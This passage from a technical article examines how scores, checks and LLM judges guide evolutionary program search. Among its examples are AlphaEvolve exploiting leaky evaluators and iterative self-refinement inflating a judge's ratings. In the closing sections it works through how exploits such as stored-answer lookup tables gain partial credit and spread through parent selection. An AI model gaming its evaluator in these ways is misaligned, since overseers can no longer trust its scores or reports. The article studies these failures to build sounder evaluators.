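| The tiling above without C | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| No tiles | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The penalty guides the search from the empty grid onward, but it does not measure how many changes a candidate needs. The tiling without C is one tile away from the best answer, yet it scores worse than a single tile over the whole grid, which shares nothing with that answer. A search that kept only the better-scoring of the two would discard the nearly finished tiling.

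The rule against overlaps is still a pass-fail check. Two tiles that share one square get the same infinite penalty as many tiles piled in one corner. This may do little harm, because a program can easily check that a space is free before it places a tile. Leaving exactly one gap in every row and column is harder, since each tile affects several rows and columns.

AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all grids whose size is a perfect square, the only sizes on which Georgiev and colleagues scored it. For 2025, which is 45², the optimum is 2025 + 2 × 45 − 3 = 2,112 tiles, while leaving the diagonal uncovered takes 4,048. Its programs were only sometimes optimal on other sizes. A penalty of zero shows only that a tiling is valid. Proving that no tiling uses fewer tiles is the harder part of the Olympiad problem, and AlphaEvolve did not attempt it.

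### The last convex polygon

Among any five points in a plane with no three in a line, four always form a convex quadrilateral, as Esther Klein showed in 1933. Erdős and George Szekeres then asked how many points guarantee a convex polygon with *k* corners. The proven answers are 5 for *k* = 4, 9 for *k* = 5 and 17 for *k* = 6. All three equal 2<sup>*k*−2</sup> + 1, and the conjecture is that this formula holds for every larger *k*.

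A counterexample would be a set of 2<sup>*k*−2</sup> + 1 points with no convex *k*-sided polygon. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve look for one, using the number of such polygons as the loss. For every *k* up to 8, it reached a loss of zero with 2<sup>*k*−2</sup> points, but its lowest loss with 2<sup>*k*−2</sup> + 1 points was one.

For *k* = 8, the set has 65 points. There are about 5 billion ways to choose eight of them, and in AlphaEvolve's best set only one choice forms a convex octagon. This is the lowest possible score above zero. But if the conjecture is true, no set can score zero, and this has already been proved for *k* = 4, 5 and 6.

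The five-point case shows how a loss can have a minimum just above zero. A rubber band stretched around the points touches five, four or three of them. If it touches all five, every choice of four forms a convex quadrilateral, so the loss is 5. If it touches four, the loss is 3. If it touches three, the other two points lie inside a triangle, and the line through them separates one corner from the other two. The two corners on the same side form a convex quadrilateral with the inner points. It is the only one in the set, so the loss is 1. A search could therefore improve from 5 to 3 to 1 and seem one step from success, even though no arrangement has a loss of 0.

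AlphaEvolve's results for the unsolved cases, *k* = 7 and *k* = 8, look just like its results for the solved cases, *k* = 4 to 6, where zero is impossible. This fits the conjecture, though a search stuck in a local optimum could produce the same results.

### The 99% case and the 100% case

One mathematician in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* had a score that gave too little guidance. The task was to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes as possible. A hyperplane is the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat plane. AlphaEvolve easily found solutions with *n* hyperplanes, or *n* − 1 with a hint, but then kept trying new ideas with no sign of which were getting closer to a better solution.

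The mathematician asked about using partial scores, where 5.1 would mean a six-hyperplane solution that was close to needing only five. The natural measure was the share of edges sliced, but the mathematician warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a fairly high penalty for each missed edge. The search could then pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

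Soiffer, Itty and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube*, studied a problem of this kind with other tools. A hypercube is a cube in any number of dimensions, and in ten dimensions it has 1,024 corners and 5,120 edges. By 1971, Mike Paterson had found a way to slice every edge with nine hyperplanes. Nobody improved on this for more than fifty years, until Soiffer and colleagues found a way to do it with eight.

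Before that, several searches with eight hyperplanes had come very close:

| Search | Edges sliced | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve | 5,100 | 99.61% |
| OpenEvolve, told to use groups of equal coefficients | 5,112 | 99.84% |
| A search program written by hand | 5,114 | 99.88% |
| CPro1, in which an LLM writes many separate search programs | 5,114 | 99.88% |
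| A CPro1 program with changes by the researchers | 5,120 | 100% |

Soiffer and colleagues had worked on the handwritten program for over a year. They sliced the last six edges by restricting the solutions they searched for. In ten dimensions, ten coefficients and an offset define a hyperplane. In the best solution from one CPro1 run on a 15-dimensional cube, the first 13 coefficients of every hyperplane were equal. They added a similar restriction to a different CPro1 program, which then found eight hyperplanes that slice every edge. In the solution they published, the first six coefficients of every hyperplane are equal.

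With six equal coefficients, the 5,120 edges fall into 320 groups of between 1 and 60 edges, and a hyperplane slices either all the edges in a group or none. The search could score a candidate by the number of edges or groups it sliced. Soiffer and colleagues found that counting edges worked better for finding incomplete solutions with high totals, while counting groups worked better for finding complete ones. This is probably because, when the search counts edges, a group of 60 adds as much to the score as 60 groups of one, so a candidate can score well without slicing the small groups that a complete solution must include.

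The winning program also changed its score during the search. If an edge went unsliced for a long time, the program raised that edge's weight. Suppose a change would slice one missing edge but lose two others. If every edge has a weight of 1, the change lowers the score by 1. Once the missing edge has a weight of 3, the same change raises the score by 1, so the search can leave a local optimum. The weights affect only the score that guides the search. The final check still requires every edge, and a short program can test all 5,120.

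It is still hard to tell which near misses can be completed. In ten dimensions, the best known set of seven hyperplanes slices 5,088 edges, or 99.4%, and Soiffer and colleagues have no method for proving that seven can't slice them all. In 15 dimensions, their best set of 12 hyperplanes slices all but 12 of 245,760 edges. That is 99.995% of the edges, compared with 99.88% before the breakthrough in ten dimensions, but they have not found a complete solution.

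### Errors that shrink forever

Another mathematician in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, watching a score approach a target of −0.5, remarked, "I don't think it's ever going to actually get there". In some problems, a score can get arbitrarily close to its target without reaching it. The best-known examples come from fast multiplication, where the aim is to use as few multiplications as possible.

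Suppose we want to multiply *x*<sub>0</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*t* by *y*<sub>0</sub> + *y*<sub>1</sub>*t* and ignore the term in *t*². We need two results, *x*<sub>0</sub>*y*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>0</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>0</sub>. Additions and multiplications by fixed constants are free. An exact method needs three multiplications, but two are enough for an approximate one. Choose a small number ε and compute

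*P* = *x*<sub>0</sub>*y*<sub>0</sub>

*Q* = (*x*<sub>0</sub> + ε*x*<sub>1</sub>)(*y*<sub>0</sub> + ε*y*<sub>1</sub>)

Then *P* is the first result, and the second is almost

(*Q* − *P*)/ε = *x*<sub>0</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>0</sub> + ε*x*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub>

The last term is the error. For 3 + 2*t* and 5 + 4*t*, the second result should be 22. The approximate method gives 22.8 when ε is 0.1, 22.08 when it is 0.01 and 22.008 when it is 0.001. A search limited to two multiplications and scored on its error could keep improving forever, even though no exact solution uses only two multiplications.

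The rank of a product is the smallest number of multiplications needed to compute it exactly, and the border rank is the smallest number needed to compute it with arbitrarily small error. According to *Partial Homogenization and the Structure of Optimal Algebraic Algorithms* (2026), if we keep the first *d* terms of a product like the one above, its rank is 2*d* − 1 and its border rank is *d*. With ten terms, an exact method needs 19 multiplications and an approximate one needs 10. For a version of 2 × 2 matrix multiplication in which one entry is always zero, the rank is 6 and the border rank is 5.

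A tiny ε keeps the error small, but it also makes *P* and *Q* almost equal, so subtracting them loses most of their accurate digits. In ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, an ε of 10<sup>−12</sup> leaves only about four correct digits in the example above. *Stability Improvements for Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2023) concludes that such methods are not useful in practice. They are important in theory, though. *New results in canonical polyadic decomposition over finite fields* (2025) describes them as essential to most progress on fast matrix multiplication, because mathematicians can convert them into ordinary algorithms for large matrices with almost no loss of speed.

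For 3 × 3 matrices, the best known exact method uses 23 multiplications. Mathematicians have proved that at least 19 are necessary, but nobody knows whether 22 would be enough. The border rank is at most 20, so the error can be arbitrarily small with 20, 21 or 22 multiplications. A tiny error at 22 is therefore no evidence that an exact method with 22 multiplications exists.

In *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, Andreini, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) looked for better evidence in the size of the coefficients. Each multiplication has three lists of coefficients: one combines entries of the first matrix, one combines entries of the second, and one adds the product to the results. For each multiplication, they multiplied the lengths of the three lists together, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. They call the total over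 all multiplications the weight. If the error approaches zero while the weight stays below some limit, an exact method with the same number of multiplications must exist.

| Multiplications | Error relative to the exact answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | about 630,000 |
| 23 | 5.3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | about 76 |

With 23 multiplications, the error fell to the limit of computer precision while the coefficients stayed small. With 22, halving the error roughly doubled the weight, as we would expect if the search was approaching a solution that doesn't exist. Andreini and colleagues treat this as support for the hypothesis that 23 is the minimum, but it isn't proof, because a search from another starting point might still find an exact method with 22.

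Failing to reach a small error is weak evidence too. Andreini and colleagues trained seven networks for each number of multiplications from 16 to 24. None of the 14 networks with 20 or 21 multiplications reached a loss below 0.001 on fresh examples, even though arbitrarily good approximations exist at both sizes.

An evaluator can prevent endless improvement by setting a maximum size for the coefficients. If no exact method exists within that limit, the error can't fall below some positive value, so the search eventually stops improving. The limit has to be large enough not to exclude an exact method.

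### Share of correct cells in grid puzzles

Small errors are also hard to interpret when most of a candidate is right by default. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* scored programs for visual puzzles by the share of cells they coloured correctly in the example grids. In many such puzzles, the output looks a lot like the input. If a grid has 100 cells and the rule changes eight of them, a program that copies the input scores 92%.

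Suppose a rule moves a 2 × 2 block of cells three places to the right on an otherwise blank 10 × 10 grid. Four cells must become blank and four others must be filled.

| What the program does | Wrong cells | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | 8 | 92% |
| Moves the block one place right | 8 | 92% |
| Moves the block two places right | 4 | 96% |
| Erases the block | 4 | 96% |
| Moves the block three places right | 0 | 100% |

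A program that moves the block one place takes the right approach, but it scores the same as copying and lower than erasing the block. This is a mild version of a trap function, because a search that follows the score may build on the program that erases the block.

Rescaling the score so that 92% counts as zero would show people progress more accurately, but it would not help this search. The search chose parents by comparing two programs at a time, and rescaling does not change which one scores higher. A score based on the block's distance from its target would rank the programs better, but someone would first have to know that the puzzle is about moving a block.

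Three example runs in the experiment started from random programs. After 200 generations, their best programs got 79.73%, 93.50% and 83.18% of the cells right, but none reproduced all the example grids. We can't tell whether 93.50% was real progress without knowing what a program that just copied the input would have scored.

A program could score perfectly on the examples and still be wrong. When the search started from programs written by an LLM, it found programs that got every cell of every example right for nine puzzles. Three of the nine failed on the test grid, so their rules fitted the examples but were not the intended ones.

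### Leaks between the sampled points

A loss can be unreliable because of how the evaluator computes it. Many constraints apply at infinitely many points, but a program can test only some of those points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function −sin²(10π*x*) passes because it is zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere between them and falls as low as −1.

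Georgiev and colleagues call such an evaluator leaky, and AlphaEvolve repeatedly exploited such leaks. The first problem they tried was about the area under products of a function with shifted copies of itself. Their evaluator estimated these areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that made the estimates fail and earned an impossibly high score.

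They later realised that they should have allowed only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. For a step function, the area changes linearly as the copy shifts between consecutive multiples of the step width. Its highest and lowest values therefore occur at those multiples, so a finite number of checks covers every possible shift. The same restriction worked well on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved on the best published results.

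Rounding in computer arithmetic can also lead a check to accept invalid solutions. Most programs use floating-point numbers, which keep only about 16 digits. The point (0.1, 0.3) lies on the line *y* = *x* + 0.2, but a typical program computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004 and concludes that the point is off the line. The usual fix is to accept small differences, which also lets in points that are slightly off the line. In the cylinder problem, Georgiev and colleagues worried that nearly parallel cylinders would pass the check because of such rounding errors, so they required all the contacts to lie within a cube 100 units wide.

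### Exact arithmetic and rigorous bounds

One remedy is to compute with fractions, which have no rounding error. Georgiev and colleagues did this when they searched for arrangements of points and lines with as many points as possible on the lines. They allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept are fractions, so the program could decide exactly whether a point was on a line. But some arrangements don't fit on a whole-number grid, so the search could never find them.

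Fractions also take longer to compute with than floating-point numbers. For a problem about how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be concentrated, Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast floating-point evaluator and a slower one that used fractions. A search can use the fast evaluator to guide it and then verify results with the exact one.

Sometimes a good choice of numbers removes the problem. Soiffer and colleagues' hyperplanes have whole-number coefficients and offsets of 0.5, and the corners of their cube have coordinates of 1 or −1. The sum that decides which side of a hyperplane a corner is on is therefore always a whole number. It is always at least 0.5 from the offset, so a tiny rounding error can't change the answer.

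An evaluator can also reject candidates that are too near the boundary between valid and invalid to judge reliably. In the convex-polygon search, a set of points scored minus infinity if two points were very close together or three were almost in a line. This makes it unlikely that rounding will cause a dented polygon to pass as convex, but it could also reject a valid set that is tightly packed.

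When a constraint must hold at infinitely many points, a rigorous bound can extend a check at sampled points to the points between them. Suppose a function's slope is never steeper than *L*, and the samples are *h* apart. Every point is then within *h*/2 of a sample, so the function can't be more than *Lh*/2 below its value at the nearest sample. If *L* is 2 and *h* is 0.1, a value of at least 0.1 at every sample proves that the function is never negative. With the same spacing, the function −sin²(10π*x*) has slopes of up to about 31, so it would need to be at least 1.57 at every sample. It is zero at all of them, so it fails the check.

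Georgiev and colleagues used this kind of reasoning for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator worked out the largest object that could follow it. The evaluator moved the object in very small steps, because testing it at only a few positions would have missed collisions in between. It counted only the small cells of space that were certain to stay inside the corridor throughout. This guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, slightly less than their best estimate of 1.84. The guaranteed volume is still higher than their estimates for the two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

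A very small error can sometimes be used to prove that an exact solution exists. The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. Georgiev and colleagues placed a fixed number of spheres of radius 1 around the centre and added a penalty of 2 − *d* for each pair whose centres were a distance *d* < 2 apart. A total penalty below about 10<sup>−20</sup> was small enough for them to prove that an exact arrangement exists. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 spheres to 593.

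Such proofs are easier when the constraints leave some slack, such as when the spheres have a little room to move. Touching cylinders have no slack because every distance must be exactly 2. The calculations by Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai took about four months of computer time for one arrangement of seven cylinders and about a month for another. AlphaEvolve found its arrangement in two hours, but someone would still have to prove that an exact one lies nearby.

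## Ratings by a model judge

When no formula can measure quality, such as how well an essay is written or how appealing a recipe is, the evaluator can have an LLM judge read and rate each candidate. A judge can also look for code faults that the tests don't cover. When a program can compute the score, though, Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve's users to compute it deterministically.

### Scores, checklists and comparisons

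A model judge can provide a signal for search in three ways. In the simplest, the judge gets the task, a list of criteria and one candidate, and returns a single score, for example from 1 to 10.

With a checklist, the judge answers yes or no for each requirement, and the score is the share of requirements the candidate meets. This is like scoring by the share of tests passed, but with a judge instead of a test runner. Every requirement has the same weight unless the user changes it.

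In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one. To rank four candidates, an evaluator can run all six comparisons and count each candidate's wins. Comparing every pair of *n* candidates takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judge calls, so 100 candidates require 4,950 calls, compared with 100 calls to score each candidate once.

### Ties between similar candidates

Judges often give similar candidates the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied, compared with 16% in the reference scores that Landesberg treated as the truth.

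Landesberg measured how much of the possible gain over random picking the judge recovered. For example, if picking a response at random gives an average quality of 0.60 and always picking the best gives 0.80, a judge whose picks average 0.64 has recovered 20% of the possible gain. GPT-5 recovered 21.0%.

The usual check on a judge would not have revealed this problem. GPT-5's scores had a seemingly respectable correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising that some prompts get worse responses than others, which doesn't help a search that works on one task.

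The judge's results also improved when Landesberg made the choice easier by adding a deliberately bad response to each set. The overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the recovery to 67.2%. Choices in a search are more likely to be hard, because the candidates often descend from the same few parents. In a pilot with only 24 prompts, where one model wrote all four responses, the judge recovered 2.2% of the possible gain.

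On 7,000 pairs, pairwise comparison cut the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 easy pairs inflated both recovery figures. The judge could therefore detect many differences that its scores did not show. But when Landesberg ran full sets of comparisons among four responses and counted the tokens, pairwise comparison did worse than single scores with both judges he tried. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate at finding the one correct attempt among several faulty ones than at comparing it with one faulty attempt at a time.

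The choice of judge also made a large difference. With single scores on 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 47.7%, and Llama-3.3-70B recovered 18.6%.

### The luckiest of sixteen equal candidates

A judge may also give the same candidate different scores on different occasions. Suppose a search has 16 candidates that all deserve a 6 out of 10, and each rating is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of 16 such errors averages 1.77 points, so the top-rated candidate will get about 7.8 on average, even though it is no better than the others. With four candidates, the top rating would average about 7.0, so a search that rates more candidates appears to make more progress.

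Now suppose that one of the 16 candidates deserves a 7. It gets the top rating 26% of the time, compared with 6% under random choice, but the search will still usually build on one of the others. Averaging nine ratings per candidate reduces the standard deviation to a third of a point, and the better candidate then gets the highest average 87% of the time. This takes 144 judge calls instead of 16.

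A lucky rating can also slow a search in later rounds. If the search stores the 7.8 and never rates that candidate again, a new candidate that deserves a 7 has only about a 22% chance of beating that score, even though the new candidate is a point better.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in searches where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the search kept the best one if it answered more questions correctly than the current version. When the search scored versions on 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The errors came from the small sample of questions rather than from a judge, but selection inflates the top score in the same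 way.

### Errors that follow style

Averaging ratings reduces random errors but leaves consistent ones. Consistent errors matter when they favour some candidates over others. A judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the candidates correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

Style often causes such errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a report on several months of improving prompts automatically, Wahi found that judges gave too much credit to code with clean structure, conventional names and descriptive comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs. Suppose a judge adds two points for tidy comments. A program with tidy comments that deserves a 5 will average 7, while an untidy one that deserves a 6 will average 6. Taking more ratings makes it more certain that the worse program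 wins.

In one of Wahi's searches, a prompt change raised the judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge was more likely to accept, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Wahi's test sets were small, with 9 to 100 cases each, but this result does not depend on small differences.

### Evolution guided by a checklist

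Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, tested whether a judge could guide an evolutionary search with no computed score at all. Their system, MADE, works like this:

1. An LLM splits the user's request into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart has a title.
2. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, writes four candidates.
3. A stronger model, GPT-4o, judges which requirements each candidate meets and explains what is wrong.
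4. The search keeps the best candidate and chooses the top two as parents. The small model revises them using the judge's comments.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat for three rounds. On DevAI, a benchmark of software projects, the share of requirements met rose from 48.49% for the best of the first four candidates to 61.92% after the third round. These figures count a requirement only if the candidate also meets the earlier requirements it depends on. GPT-Pilot, the best of three other systems, met 39.89%. MADE was almost nine points ahead before its search began, and the search added another 13 points.

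However, the share of projects that met every requirement fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. These percentages are consistent with a drop from two projects to one out of 55, so the fall may be due to chance. Still, the search met more requirements without finishing more projects. A candidate's checklist score rises with each requirement it meets, whether or not the project works as a whole.

Written comments accounted for part of the gain on another benchmark, in which the system writes code to reproduce a chart. MADE averaged 59.85 out of 100 with the judge's scores and comments, and 54.30 with the scores alone. A single attempt by GPT-4.1-mini averaged 46.20. This fits the earlier evidence that written feedback helps a generator revise its work, though most of the improvement over a single attempt remained without the comments.

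The judge agent that guided the search also produced the final chart scores and rated the answers on BigGen, a test of reasoning and other abilities, where the average rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. If the judge consistently gives higher scores to outputs with some feature, the search can add that feature and raise the final score without improving the output. Zhao, Yang and colleagues don't say who or what decided whether the final DevAI projects met the requirements, so none of the reported gains comes from a judge known to be independent of the search.

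They also left out a comparison with independent sampling. The starting figure on DevAI is for the best of four candidates. Each later round kept at least one candidate and wrote at most three new ones, so three rounds could add as many as nine more. Some of the gain may come from having more candidates to choose from.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by having it rate the same charts repeatedly with its randomness turned up. They found that 89.5% of the variation in single ratings came from differences between charts. This is reassuring for a varied set of charts, but less so late in a search, when the candidates are more alike. If the charts' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the judge's random error would have a standard deviation of about 7. If a search then narrowed its candidates until their true scores had a standard deviation of only 5 points,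 differences in quality would account for about 35% of the variation in ratings.

### FunSearch for baking recipes

*Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026) adapted FunSearch to write recipes for the Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American cooking contest. A strict check first discarded recipes that broke the rules, for example by using two official Pillsbury ingredients instead of one. A judge then rated the rest from 1 to 5. The recipe counted for 70% of the rating and an accompanying story for 30%. When several recipes tied for the best rating in a run, the system picked one at random.

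After each run, four LLMs rated the chosen recipe's creativity. Searches of 5, 15 and 30 rounds averaged 3.92, 3.84 and 3.93 out of 5, so longer searches did not clearly improve the ratings. Thirty human entries from the contest, including the winner, averaged 3.64.

Compared with a single round, repeated rounds raised the judge's rating that guided the search from 4.00 to 4.71 but left the final creativity rating almost unchanged. The two ratings used different criteria. Creativity was only a small part of the guiding rating, which also covered taste, appearance, appeal to a crowd and the story.

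Anderson and colleagues then varied the judge and the generator's temperature, which controls how random the output is. They concluded that the judge mattered most. Among 180 recipes, those chosen with a smaller judge (Meta's 8B model) averaged 0.16 points higher for creativity than those chosen with a larger one (17B). Temperature had no clear effect on the overall rating.

This effect is too small to call the choice of judge decisive, since judge and temperature together explained only about 2% of the variation in creativity ratings. The final raters were also LLMs, and one of them was the 17B judge. That overlap probably doesn't explain the result, because we might expect it to favour the recipes the 17B judge had chosen, and those scored lower. Nobody cooked or tasted the recipes, so we don't know whether people would have liked them better.

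### Rising ratings without better essays

Researchers need ratings from people to find out whether a rising model rating means a better text. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this. An LLM rated each of 23 college application essays from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the same model, with a different prompt, rewrote the essay. After five rounds, three human annotators rated each version using the same criteria, without seeing the others.

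With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's ratings rose well above the human ones. The human ratings stalled and then fell in the last round. Both ratings kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. In one series of versions, the judge's style rating rose from 5 to 9, although the later versions changed little except for some added sentences about leadership.

The gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones seems to have depended on what the judge had already seen. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier versions and comments gave ratings close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the writer and the judge to misread the criteria in the same way. Luck in selection can't explain the gap, because the system always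 continued with the newest version and never chose between candidates.

The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Pan and colleagues say their study was the first to find such a gap between a model judge and people using identical criteria, though they acknowledge that other researchers found related problems at about the same time.

A stronger judge doesn't always solve the problem. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports an experiment with newer models on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the best two went into the next prompt. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8.

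One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that 1–2 and 2–3 become 1–3. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed held-out tests. The typical program also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which do not touch. Every program passed all the visible tests, so their scores could differ only in the judge's half. The judge described the faulty line as correct and gave the program full marks.

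A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96. When Gozel asked both judges to solve the task themselves, Haiku succeeded three times out of three and Opus succeeded once. A judge's general ability was therefore a poor predictor of how well it judged this task.

Gozel also had the judge write its own solution first and then compare each program with it. This removed the problem on the interval task, where the judge's solution was right. On a task about reading durations, the judge's solution was wrong, and the number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The generator solved the other two tasks from the first round, so there was no gap between scores and held-out results. The study covered four tasks, with two runs of each main version, so it shows that a strong judge can mislead a search but not how often this happens.

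Adding a second judge may not help if both make the same mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that when researchers trained a model to satisfy three judges, a fourth judge not used in the training accepted 85% of the model's wrong answers, up from 56%.

### Judges and tests as selectors of code patches

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge with tests as ways to choose among the same candidate patches. A coding agent made 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and requests from software projects, and each method chose one of the resulting patches. The benchmark's own tests, which neither method could use, decided whether that patch was correct.

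The judge was a 14B model that Jain and colleagues trained on correct and incorrect attempts. Its input was the patch and a record of the agent's work, and its output was "yes" or "no" for whether the attempt had succeeded. The score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Unlike a whole-number rating from 1 to 10, this score can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so ties are rare.

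In the other method, a trained model wrote new tests for each problem. The evaluator discarded patches that did worse than others on the project's existing tests and ranked the rest by how many of the new tests they passed.

| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, with no choice | 34.4% |
| Judge that sees only the patch | 37.6% |
| Judge that sees the patch and the agent's record | 42.8% |
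| Tests | 43.7% |
| Judge and tests combined | 51.0% |
| A correct patch whenever there is one | 64.4% |

The judge and the tests did about equally well but had different weaknesses. The tests left many patches tied. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many of the tests failed to reproduce the bug or rejected even the correct patch. On a few problems, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

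The judge could distinguish between patches that tied on the tests, but it relied partly on what the agent had written about its own work. In one incorrect attempt, the agent's announcement "Great! The fix works." was among the parts of the record that received the most attention from the judge. The table also shows that the judge did worse without the record, but this alone doesn't prove the judge was biased, since a record of what the agent did can contain real evidence about whether the patch works.

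To combine the methods, Jain and colleagues kept only the patches that the judge scored highest, then added each patch's judge score to the number of tests it passed. Suppose three patches remain:

| Patch | Tests passed | Judge's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.30 | 8.30 |
| B | 8 | 0.90 | 8.90 |
| C | 7 | 0.95 | 7.95 |

Patch B wins. Because the judge's score is never more than 1, it can break ties between patches but can't make up for a failed test. The judge has more influence in the first step, where it can remove a patch no matter how many tests the patch passes. Without that step, the combination solved 49.8% of the problems instead of 51.0%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the step helps by removing weak patches that might otherwise rank higher because of a bad test.

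Combining the tests and the judge achieved about 55% of the possible gain over a single attempt, compared with 31% for the tests alone and 28% for the judge alone. Improving the tests was also a good use of computing time. Five more attempts at each problem raised the combined result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test writing raised it to 49.3%.

These figures are for choosing among finished patches. Jain and colleagues did not have the agent build on the patches that scored well, so the experiment did not test how reliable the combined score would remain over many rounds of search.

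## Whether partial credit is easier to game than a strict check

A complete exploit gets full marks under either kind of score, but an exploit that only partly works earns credit only under a partial-credit score. For example, a program that does nothing but return stored correct answers to 90 of 100 tests scores 0.9 by the share of tests passed but fails a strict check.

### The case against partial credit

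Partial credit rewards an exploit for each part of the score it captures. Because a search builds on high-scoring candidates, however they earned their scores, it can then put an exploit together in small steps. Under a strict check, an exploit earns nothing until it is complete, so the search has to find the whole exploit at once.

Suppose an evaluator holds secret answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. An honest program would work out each answer from the question, while an exploit would print a fixed list of 20 answers. If the score is the share of correct answers, the search can start with 20 "no"s, change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises the score. The search then needs at most 21 submissions to find the full list. With a strict check, it would need about 524,000 on average, as with the 20-bit needle.

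In this example, partial credit reduces the coupling width (the number of parts that must change together before the score changes) from 20 to 1. It does the same for legitimate solutions, which is why people use it. Silva's results on coupling width are about programs in general, so applying them to exploits is an inference, but the argument doesn't depend on whether a high-scoring program does the intended task.

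On some tasks, partial credit could also guide a search more reliably towards an exploit than towards an honest solution. When the score is the share of tests passed, a program that stores answers passes one more test for each answer it stores, whatever the task. An honest program may not improve as steadily. A compiler that lacks one basic feature can fail nearly every test, then pass most of them once the feature works. This is also an inference, and it would not apply to tasks where honest programs improve gradually.

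Some partial-credit scores cannot be raised by incomplete exploits. In the cap set search, a program can raise its score only by producing a larger valid set. Similarly, in their audit, Oved and colleagues found exploits on the language-model server task but none on the two geometry tasks, where the evaluator verified the construction itself. All three tasks had graded scores, so grading alone cannot explain the difference.

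### How an exploit spreads through parent selection

Suppose a search has ten candidates. Nine are honest and score 0.6, and one is an exploit that scores 0.9. Each round produces ten children, and each child keeps its parent's score. The exploit's expected share of the population depends on how the search picks parents:

| How the search picks parents | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
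|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the score | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| In proportion to exp(score/0.1) | 10% | 69% | 98% |
| Only the top scorer | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| By a strict check that all ten fail | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The second row applies FunSearch's formula to single programs, with a temperature of 0.1. The exploit is exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, times as likely to become a parent as any one honest candidate. Against nine honest candidates, it produces 20/(20 + 9), or 69%, of the children. The next round has about seven exploits with a weight of 20 each and three honest candidates with a weight of 1 each, so 98% of the children are exploits.

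Something like this happened in SpecBench's C compiler task, where a search favored a lookup table over a real compiler. A strict check would have failed both, so it would have provided no basis for choosing the table or for keeping the compiler.

A complete exploit spreads faster under a strict check. If it passes, it scores 1 and the honest candidates score 0. With the same formula, it is about 22,000 times as likely as any one of them to become a parent, and it produces more than 99.9% of the next generation. Under partial credit, with the honest candidates still at 0.6, it would produce about 86%.

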